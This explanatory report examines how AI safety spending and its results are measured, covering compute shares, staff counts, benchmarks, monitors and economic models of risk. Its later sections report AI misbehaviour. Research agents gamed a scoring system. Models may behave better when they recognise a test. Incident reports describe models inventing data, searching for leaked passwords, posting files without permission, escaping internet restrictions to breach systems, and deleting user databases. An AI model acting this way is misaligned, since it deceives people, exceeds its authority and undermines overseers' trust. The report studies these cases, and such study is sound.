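The public filing allows a rough calculation. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, including running Claude for customers, cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. The table assumes that the July week was typical and that each unit of computing cost the same.

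| Research as a share of the computing bill | Safety computing in six months |
|---|---|
| 25% | about $134 million |
| 50% | about $269 million |
| 100% | about $537 million |

The last row is an upper limit under Anthropic's counting rule, because some of the bill certainly went on serving customers. Salaries would be extra. Even the first row is more than twice the 80,000 Hours estimate for the whole field in 2020, which suggests that companies now pay for a large part of AI safety work. Totals that include only grants and government programmes leave out this company spending.

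### Six, thirteen or twenty percent

A hypothetical company uses 100 units of computing for research. It uses six for purely safety work, such as testing whether a model would deceive the people running it. It uses another 14 for work with two purposes, such as training the model to follow instructions more accurately, which prevents some accidents and also pleases customers. It uses the remaining 80 purely to make the model more capable.

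| Rule for the 14 dual-purpose units | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Count them all as capability | 6% |
| Count half as safety | 13% |
| Count them all as safety | 20% |

The company can honestly report any of these shares if it states which rule it used. The first rule is the hardest to inflate, but it leaves out work that reduces harm. Counting half is a compromise that no evidence supports, because nobody has measured how the benefit divides. The third rule lets a company count ordinary product development as safety work, and it is the most likely to appeal to a company that wants to look responsible.

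Anthropic's rule is close to the first, so a broader rule would put its share above 6 percent. The size of the increase depends on how much of Anthropic's research serves both purposes, and the 14 units in the example are not an estimate of that amount.

A change in how a company counts safety spending can look like a change in its priorities. If the company reports 6 percent one year and 20 percent the next, it may have more than tripled its safety work, or it may have reclassified the same 14 units. Comparisons between years or between companies therefore require the same counting rule for both.

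The best rule for what to count also depends on the purpose. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for limiting how much computing companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, since companies could redescribe their projects to avoid the limit. They don't count everything as capability work, which they accept would be simplest, because they want companies to be free to use their remaining computing for safety.

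That caution makes sense for a limit, where the main danger is that companies will disguise capability research as safety research. But the same rule could mislead a funder deciding which safety problems are neglected. A problem might look neglected only because all the work on it also improves products.

### Counting people

Staff counts include some of the safety work that measures of computing miss. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist, whose article Mint carried, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. They declined to say, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It found 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies. Glass.ai estimated that the companies had more than 11,000 employees in total,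 so at most about 3.4 percent worked full time on safety.

The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. It probably missed employees with no public profile or no mention of safety in their job descriptions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but gave no figures, and xAI did not reply.

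Anthropic objected that its part of the total, 119, "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety is part of all its key teams. This is a fair objection to counting job titles. If 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 100 full-time specialists, but a search for specialists would miss all of them. However, Anthropic could have resolved the objection by publishing a better count.

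Only a very large error would change the general picture. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true share would still be below 7 percent. Safety staff would make up a third of the workforce only if Glass.ai had missed about nine out of ten of them.

Staff can also move quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were moving.

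The second group alone is nearly as large as the entire safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic in March. It is only about 2 percent of the company, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the blog thezvi. Some of those moving will work on compliance, which another company might not count as safety at all. If they return to their old teams when training begins, a December staff count would overstate the number for the following year.

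The delay probably loses Anthropic some revenue, because new models bring in customers. No safety budget would include that loss. If the extra weeks prevent serious harm, the lost revenue may be among the company's more useful safety spending.

### A constant share of a growing budget

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose about 3.8-fold, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Suppose a hypothetical company's research computing grows at that rate while the share used for safety stays at 6 percent.

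| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All research computing | 100 units | 384 units |
| Safety | 6 units | 23 units |
| Everything else | 94 units | 361 units |
| Safety share | 6% | 6% |

The company now does nearly four times as much safety research, and the gap between safety and everything else has grown from 88 units to 338. Looking only at the share, which is unchanged, would miss both changes. Even if the share had fallen to 4 percent, safety research would have more than doubled, to about 15 units.

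Whether the share or the total matters more depends on the kind of safety work. The total is the better guide for research whose results can be reused. If researchers find a reliable way to detect deception, for example, the company can use it on many models without paying to find it again. But each new model needs its own tests, and a more capable model may need longer ones. If safety computing grows more slowly than the need for testing, the company can fall behind even while its safety budget rises.

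Readers therefore need to see the total as well as the share. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing jobs and publish how much goes to each category. In one of their illustrations, capability research takes 66 percent of all computing. In another, it takes 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent. They argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the figures would be accurate enough to check a cut from 66 to 20 percent, but a safety share the size of Anthropic's could be smaller than the error.

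### Twenty percent and one-third

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the best-known promise to devote a fixed share of resources to safety. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, to be used over the next four years.

The words "secured to date" fixed the amount in 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and 1,000 by 2027, the 20 units it had promised would be only 2 percent of its 2027 capacity. Later accounts tend to omit this condition. Mint's article, for example, describes the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, which would be a much larger promise for a growing company.

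Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment. Its unnamed sources said that the company turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that Bob McGrew, then a vice president of research, relayed the refusals. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious plans. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it, and the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company.

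The sources were anonymous, and neither McGrew nor Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, responded to Fortune's questions. But Leike complained publicly after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind", which supports the general account. OpenAI could still argue that the four years had not run out, or that other teams used computing for the same purpose. Outsiders could hardly test either argument, because OpenAI didn't specify in the pledge how much computing 20 percent was or when the team would get it.

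Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious target from outside the companies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper presents this share as a judgement about priorities rather than the result of a calculation.

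The target and the reported shares have different denominators, which makes them hard to compare.

| Figure | What is counted | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Computing for safety | Research computing in one week of July 2026 |
| Glass.ai, about 3% | Safety staff it could identify | All staff at four companies, March 2026 |
| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Computing for superalignment | Computing secured by July 2023 |
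| Bengio and colleagues, at least 33% | Spending on safety and ethical use | AI research budgets |

Anthropic might spend more than 6 percent of its research budget on safety, because a budget includes salaries and safety research can be labor-intensive. "Ethical use" could also cover work on privacy or unfair treatment that Anthropic's figure may leave out. These differences could narrow the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it. The invented company would miss the one-third target under all three of its counting rules.

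### Computing that moves elsewhere

In August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing some of its training over safety concerns, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute", as quoted by thezvi. Counting a shift like this as safety spending requires knowing how much compute the company moved and what it moved it to.

OpenAI's own figures from that month show why it matters where the computing goes. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, after finding signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

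Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly 25 of every 100 units. The restriction withdrew about 15 of those units, and 13 of them went to other models. It may well have reduced the danger from Astra, but it mostly moved units between models, so recording all 15 as new safety work would be a serious mistake.

OpenAI also introduced a new system that month to monitor its riskiest work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. If the monitored work uses 10 of a company's 100 units of computing, the monitoring adds 2 units, or about 2 percent of the new total.

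### Counting papers

Outsiders who can't see a company's budget can count its published research instead. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches.

Papers are an output, so counting them at least shows that the money produced something. The count is less useful for estimating how much companies spent, because two people might write one paper in a month and a large team might spend a year on another. Delaney and colleagues also point out that companies may have good reasons not to publish, since details of a safeguard could help someone trying to defeat it. A company with few papers may be doing little safety research, or it may be keeping its most sensitive results private.

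## What results of AI safety work can be measured

Papers are usually the first visible result of a safety budget, but they are a very indirect measure of harm avoided. Test scores are more direct because they record how a model behaves. Records of how often safeguards stop an AI system from doing something it shouldn't, and of the incidents that happen anyway, are more direct still. However, these records also depend most on what companies notice and choose to publish.

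### Papers, citations and people

AI has made papers much easier to produce, so the number of papers is now a weaker measure of research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents did safety research. Before testing a method, an agent had to write it up as a short paper with at least five references. The agents produced 1,601 of these, about 20 times the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found from three leading companies over two and a half years. If the agents' papers had been published separately, they would have added at least 8,000 citations to earlier work.

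Many of the papers were variations on one idea. In the work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98 percent of the methods used the same basic approach. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Publishing more safety papers can do harm if people trust them too much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model that it wrongly believed was safe.

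Ideas from experienced people also need testing. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ways of fixing seven kinds of failure. For three of the seven, no proposal both improved the safety score and passed a check on the model's general abilities. The test was harsh because the researchers couldn't try out their ideas and revise them.

Programmes that train safety researchers usually count graduates and the jobs they find. Suppose a programme spends $2 million on 50 people, and 40 of them work in AI safety a year later, at $50,000 per researcher. If 30 of the 40 would have found such jobs anyway, the programme added only ten researchers, at $200,000 each. It may have added even fewer if some graduates took jobs that other good candidates would have filled. The programme could estimate its effect by comparing graduates with applicants who narrowly missed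 a place, but that comparison wouldn't show whether the extra researchers made AI any safer.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark on it and compare its score with those of other models. But a more capable model may score better on a safety benchmark even if nobody has worked on its safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of passing off such general improvements as progress on safety.

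They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capability score, and the combination captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

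correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and, as with the preparedness scores, 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives an invented example with five models and two safety benchmarks.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | Rank on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
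| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.8 | −0.3 |

A company that replaced model E with model A could claim progress on benchmark X just by building a more capable model, even though its result on benchmark Y would be slightly worse.

Benchmarks of "alignment" in practice tested whether people liked a model's answers. MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.79 with capability and Chatbot Arena had one of 0.62, where Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench was as much a test of general ability as they were.

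An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer in that respect. But the improvement would probably have happened without the safety budget, so a funder shouldn't credit the budget with it. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. The percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier and may not hold for current ones.

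One way around the problem is to test the same model before and after a safety treatment, as Chen and colleagues did. Another is to track safety and capability side by side. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, which are mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automated research speeds up capability more than safety, and proposes measures to fill the gap.

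### Ten failures that AI agents could fix

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to test for. They included deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into helping with a harmful request. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small, publicly available model. The agents saw each other's results and tried to raise the score on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was

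share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 percent has therefore closed a quarter of the gap. The study combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. A method that closed 40 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, though its ordinary average would be 27 percent, so agents had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. A separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

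The top score still exaggerates how good a method is, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and for all ten failures the top method beat the untrained model there too. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the selected methods reduced almost every failure, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

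This is good evidence that the agents fixed more than the particular questions they were working on. Agents that worked on only one benchmark, rather than several, did not find a fix that generalised. But the agents succeeded only on failures the researchers had chosen in advance. Less sycophancy on an unseen sycophancy test doesn't show that the model will behave well in a situation nobody has thought to test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rare or unknown failures have no benchmark for an agent to work on. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

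An early trial on a more powerful model is weaker evidence. An agent retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65 percent on a simulated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent used the same audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so that score may be partly luck. The audit also covered only the ten failures.

A monitoring system confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor counted only the cheating it recognised. In 26 of the 39 attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. No cheating attempt became the reported method for any failure.

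### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2 percent. If further training raises recognition to 90 percent, the measured rate will fall to 1 percent, although users are no safer. In their work on the larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested, which removes part of this problem.

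Tests can also be too short. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that some behaviour appears only over repeated interactions or long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A model could well score worse on the new tests than on the old ones, even if it had become safer in the meantime.

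### One decision in 47,000

Records of AI systems doing real work are less artificial than test results. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and a monitoring system checked each action before it went ahead. Business Today reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 went to people.

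The block rate measures how often the monitor blocks an action, not how often agents misbehave. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says of a similar product that a monitor can miss real problems and flag legitimate work. One block in 47,000 decisions is about 21 per million. The table shows three ways this rate could fall to 12 per million. All of its figures except the starting rate are invented.

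| Per million decisions | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Total blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 8 |
| Agents behave better | 5 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| Monitor gets worse | 20 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Monitor makes fewer false alarms | 20 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The last three rows have the same block rate, but the number of harmful actions that get through ranges from 2 to 17. The rate would also fall if agents split their work into smaller steps. Twice as many decisions with the same number of blocks would halve the rate to one in 94,000 without any improvement in safety.

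Planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor blocks is more practical than checking unblocked decisions at random. With 8 harmful actions missed per million decisions, a reviewer checking at random would have to read about 125,000 on average to find one. If the monitor blocks 600 of 1,000 planted actions, its detection rate is about 60 percent. Reviewers can then read a sample of the other blocked actions to estimate how many were really harmful. In the first row, the monitor blocked 12 harmful actions per million decisions, and dividing 12 by 0.6 gives the 20 attempts. This estimate will be too low if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the planted kind, which is quite likely if agents try to hide it.

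### Counting incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI began regularly reporting unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which a model searched public code for leaked passwords to software services and invented earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. In another case, a model posted a file of research data online without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that OpenAI may report an incident even if it caused no harm.

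The six incidents OpenAI reported can't be converted into a rate, because it didn't publish how many tasks its models had carried out or how thoroughly it had searched for problems. Six incidents in a thousand tasks would be alarming, but six in a billion might be reassuring if OpenAI had found them all. OpenAI cautions that the reports don't show how common such behaviour is. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* shows that the reports are also incomplete.

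Better reporting can make the count rise while AI becomes safer, as with near misses in a factory. The figures below are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out by AI agents | 10 million | 40 million |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share that the company finds and reports | 6% | 30% |
| Reported incidents | 6 | 60 |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |

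Reported incidents rise tenfold, actual incidents double, and the risk per task halves. A newspaper would probably lead with the first of these.

The number of AI incidents on record depends on what companies decide to report. In early September 2026, outside researchers described how OpenAI's agents had left posts on a German software wiki that hardly anyone had edited in a decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI had known about the episode but hadn't disclosed it, because it didn't consider the activity a security incident and thought it resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under OpenAI's new disclosure rules, a similar episode might well appear in its reports. It is also unclear whether 17,000 posts should count as one incident or many.

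Outsiders could also use the new process to check how quickly OpenAI responds. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, though complex cases can take longer. These deadlines resemble the 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets them only if each report gives the date an employee first raised the case. One of the first six incidents dated from October 2025, so it took about 11 months to reach the public.

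### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and exploited weaknesses in other computer systems. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and accessed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI described the incident as the most severe of its kind so far.

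A plain count would give this breach the same weight as the failed attempt to cite an uploaded file. If OpenAI had one breach like it in one year and six minor incidents the next, the count would rise sixfold even though the second year was much less dangerous. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but someone has to choose the weights, as FEMA does when it puts injuries and deaths on one scale.

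The breach is strong evidence that OpenAI's controls could fail, but a July without one would have been only weak evidence that they worked. It is less clear what kind of spending would have prevented the breach. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic cyber controls could have stopped many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both insufficient controls and models that had advanced faster than the company expected. If the experts are right, some of the most useful spending would have been on ordinary computer security, which a company might not include in its safety share.

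### Incidents in the news

Public databases cover more than one company, but they only include incidents that become public. The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents from news reports and uses AI to help classify them. One of its entries, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), concerns a model that deleted users' files and entire business databases without their consent. Customers notice when their files disappear, and some complain publicly, but journalists might never find out if a model deleted files inside the company that built it.

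The OECD's monitor also includes events in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records a company's warning. The OECD sensibly labels it a "hazard" rather than an "incident", but adding the two together would make a company look more dangerous for being frank about its risks.

### From breaches to catastrophe

Much AI safety money aims to prevent a catastrophe that could kill a very large number of people. No public count includes such a catastrophe, and a few years without one can't rule out a substantial yearly risk. Serious breaches are the closest thing to near misses, but nobody knows what fraction of them would end in catastrophe. Hydrologists can estimate how often high water leads to a flood because they have seen many rivers overflow.

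Suppose companies have ten serious breaches a year. Someone who thinks that one in 1,000 would lead to catastrophe should put the yearly risk at about 1 percent, while someone who thinks it is one in a million should put it at about 0.001 percent. If better safeguards then cut the number of breaches to five without changing how dangerous each one is, both people should halve their estimates. They would agree that the safeguards had worked, but their estimates of the risk removed would differ by a factor of 1,000.

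## Estimates of how much AI risk money removes

Economists can't yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from incident records, so those who model the risk assume a probability, a value for what the catastrophe would destroy, and a formula for how fast spending lowers the probability. They then calculate a budget from these assumptions.

### Until a dollar saves a dollar

Models that recommend a budget share one condition. Keep spending until

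fall in the probability of catastrophe from the last dollar × value of what is saved = $1

The break-even test for counterterrorism used the same arithmetic for a whole budget, whereas this condition applies it to the last dollar.

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost a country $100 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening. Each time the country spends a fixed sum, the remaining risk halves. That sum is the only assumption that changes in the table.

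| Cost of halving the risk | Recommended budget | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $9 billion | 0.001% |
| $10 billion | $61 billion | 0.01% |
| $100 billion | $279 billion | 0.14% |
| $300 billion | $362 billion | 0.43% |
| $500 billion | $236 billion | 0.72% |
| $700 billion | $0 | 1% |

The budget is small in the top row because a little money removes nearly all the risk. It is zero in the bottom row because even the first dollar prevents slightly less than a dollar of harm. In between, it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody has measured what it costs to halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, so an economist could defend any row.

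### A share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers only the lives of people alive today. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during COVID-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

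Jones rearranges the shared condition as

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is 180, because $10 million is about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the formula gives 1.8 percent of GDP. Jones's only support for the 0.01 is that it seems plausible.

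The full model has a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, Jones recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. The other rows each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP a year |
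|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of it | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 10% of it | 0% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the total risk | 5.9% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Future people, as numerous as those alive now, also count | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in 33.1 percent of the simulations. Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. The range isn't based on the record of any safety programme, and a more pessimistic one would have produced many more zeros. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

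The baseline figures also seem inconsistent. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP. The recommended programme, 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, would cost nearly 160 percent of one year's GDP and remove two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40 percent of one year's GDP. It would therefore cost about four times what it saves. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare ten years of spending with a benefit measured in single years of income. When both are measured on the same basis, the first dollar spent in the baseline saves only about 40 cents, and the recommended budget is zero.

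Safety spending can still be a good investment. Spread over ten years, the 1.8 percent from the simpler formula becomes 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $50 billion for the United States, far more than the upper limit of roughly $1 billion a year for Anthropic's safety computing. The simpler formula supports some spending because it implies that the first few billion dollars do the most good, while the full model spreads the benefit more evenly over trillions. Neither version includes evidence about the effect of those first few billion, which matter most for real budgets.

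### The price of removing all the risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, first posted in 2025, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who acts for all humanity after AI has taken over running the economy. If the AI's goals match human interests, consumption grows by 5 to 40 percent a year. They calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year and for ever, to guarantee that outcome. They do not consider how effective spending would be.

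Their low-risk case assumes a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later, because the AI has flawed goals that nobody can correct. The planner would still give up at least 10 percent of consumption. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would give up about 25 percent. For a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the share is 87.5 percent.

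These results assume that the planner is fairly tolerant of risk. If the planner is as cautious as Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, it would give up almost everything to avoid extinction. Given the option not to build the AI, the planner would build it only if the chance of immediate extinction was below about 0.28 percent.

The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because the planner gives up a share of a very rich future. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, losing a quarter of it sets people back only about a year.

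More importantly, the planner is paying for complete safety, which nobody can provide. A patient who would pay $10,000 for a certain cure shouldn't pay that much for a drug that works one time in a hundred. Growiec and Prettner's calculation shows only that a reliable solution would be worth a vast sum. They may be right to conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety research, but the value of research that might not find a solution depends on its chance of success.

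### From 75 to 51 percent

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how safety work reduces risk. In the model, an AI company starts by allocating 50 percent of its computing to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Over 18 months, its AI systems advance from automating programming to outperforming top human experts, and people may permanently lose control of AI during that time.

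Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces all later danger in proportion. The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the danger added up over the whole period. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

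If customers give up services worth about two months of the period's average, the company can raise the safety share to 14.8 percent throughout the period. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss of service, the company could instead put more than a third of its computing into safety at the start and reduce the share later. That lowers the probability further, to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

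The risk falls by 24 percentage points in one case and 11 in the other, but H falls by about 49 percent in both. Gan based his figure for the productivity of safety research on a judgment rather than a measurement. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group put the risk at 40 percent under a stricter safety regime. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would lower the risk to that 40 percent, and calculated how productive the research would have to be. For the 25 percent case, he assumed that the pause would reduce H in the same proportion.

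In Gan's model, extra safety computing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if safety research is productive and the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continues, a fixed allocation with the same limit on lost services leaves the risk at 99.25 percent. Gan describes the results as "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, rather than estimated catastrophe probabilities", so it would be wrong to report the reduction without the model's assumptions.

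The model is more useful for deciding where the extra computing should come from, because that answer doesn't depend on whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent. In the main version, it should come from capability research if that research uses more than about 64 percent of the total. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the extra computing should come from its capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, and the answer can reverse if customers value extra service differently.

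### What a grant might achieve

A charitable funder usually has to choose between projects. In 2023 researchers built cost-effectiveness models for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, to help it compare ways of bringing people into AI safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize competition and two events at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship, a course, a university group and research stipends.

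Both models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of full-time work by a research scientist, and the models adjust the time of other researchers up or down. This is better than counting graduates because it gives different weights to a student's first project and a senior scientist's year. But the unit doesn't measure how much each research year reduces risk. The modellers intended their results to "support — not determine" decisions.

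FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a newer approach. In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, estimated what 18 AI safety proposals would achieve at three levels of funding. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. Each predicts whether, by the end of 2028, outsiders will take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on the project's new work. The table shows five of the 18 proposals.

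| Proposal and outcome | Funding sought | Chance without the donation | Chance with full funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians, none from the US, publicly back its campaign | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab: an outside body uses or cites its work on proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
| Transluce: two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
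| AI Safety Camp: recognised safety groups adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

The difference between the last two columns matters most to the donor. The Tarbell Center is the most likely to succeed, but the donation barely changes its chances. AI Safety Camp costs about $5,000 for each percentage point gained, and ControlAI about $32,000. The camp isn't necessarily the better grant, because adopting a research project and signing a statement may remove very different amounts of risk. FutureSearch accepts that uptake is only a proxy for impact.

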